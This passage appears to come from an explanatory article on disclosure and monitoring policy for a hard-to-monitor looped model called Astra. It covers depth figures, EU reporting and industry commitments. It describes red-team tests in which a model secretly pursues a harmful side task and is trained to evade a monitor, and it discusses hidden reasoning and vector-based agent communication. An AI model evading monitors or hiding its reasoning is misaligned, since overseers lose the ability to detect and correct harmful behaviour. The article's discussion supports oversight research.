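Outsiders can't calculate either limit for a closed model unless its developer discloses more. The most detailed disclosure plan comes from Redwood Research, which asks companies to publish depth figures for all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The figures would cover the deepest model in regular use and more typical ones. They would also cover internal prototypes, partly because a company can drop a worrying design more easily at an early stage.

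Outside evaluators would check the figures without needing to see the architecture. Redwood thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report problems to the evaluators. Companies would ideally also disclose whether their agents communicate in vectors, store them in shared memories or receive parts of each other's KV caches.

The plan also includes direct tests of monitoring, which outside experts would review about every six months. In one test, a red team gets a model to secretly pursue a harmful side task while a monitor tries to catch it. The team might start with a simple prompt and later train the model to avoid detection. Each company would also publish a policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning, explain how it weighs performance against monitoring, and say how much of its research goes into such designs.

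Published depth figures would help someone set a limit on depth, but not on total computation. For that, a company would also have to publish the maximum computation per token, perhaps as a multiple of an earlier model's.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out that it did not explain how it might define that limit. Pachocki wants companies' voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory conditions for further development that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Neither his essay nor Redwood's plan sets a limit in tokens or specifies how loops would count toward one.

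Several people quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* want an industry-wide agreement on monitoring. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, urged Pachocki to help set up a monitoring standard with careful technical specifications. Micah Carroll of OpenAI argues that companies should agree on bounds for monitoring, since none should want very capable models that can cause serious harm undetected.

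Tomek Korbak, also at OpenAI, would like the leading companies to commit to never training a large recurrent model, or any other large model that people can't monitor. He added that no such model had been trained yet, so he evidently doesn't count Astra as one. Such a commitment would have to define how much looping makes a model recurrent, and a depth figure is one way to do that.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a milder recommendation in an issue brief. It advises developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until interpretability methods, which examine a network's internals, offer similar insight. Because the advice applies only when all else is equal, a company could follow it and still choose a looped model for its lower cost.

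Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the AI Office a report by the time a new model reaches the market, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The report covers evaluations, safety measures and reports from outside evaluators, and includes five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. TNW doesn't mention loop counts or depth among the contents, and text samples can't supply them because two models can write the same answer with very different amounts of computation.

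Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, wants a law to let independent experts examine companies' architectural decisions and report to the government and the public. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, he compares the dispute over Astra to people arguing about public companies' finances on social media instead of relying on audited accounts. The post supports such a law but calls for voluntary steps first, because governments don't yet seem to have bodies that could do the work.

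Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objects that publishing technical methods helps them spread, so any disclosure should require an extraordinary public interest. A depth figure reveals much less than a full description of the architecture, but Pachocki's one comparison with GPT-4 was enough for outsiders to start guessing how many loops Astra runs.

Achiam also considers readable chains of thought too fragile to be the basis of long-term safety. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon agrees and predicts that, within a year, monitors that look inside the network will work at least as well as those that read the chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt doubts that interpretability will be strong enough by then, and warns that it could outperform reading the chain of thought just because written reasoning had lost nearly all its value. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that even if a useful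 tool will eventually fail, that is no reason to break it before a replacement exists.
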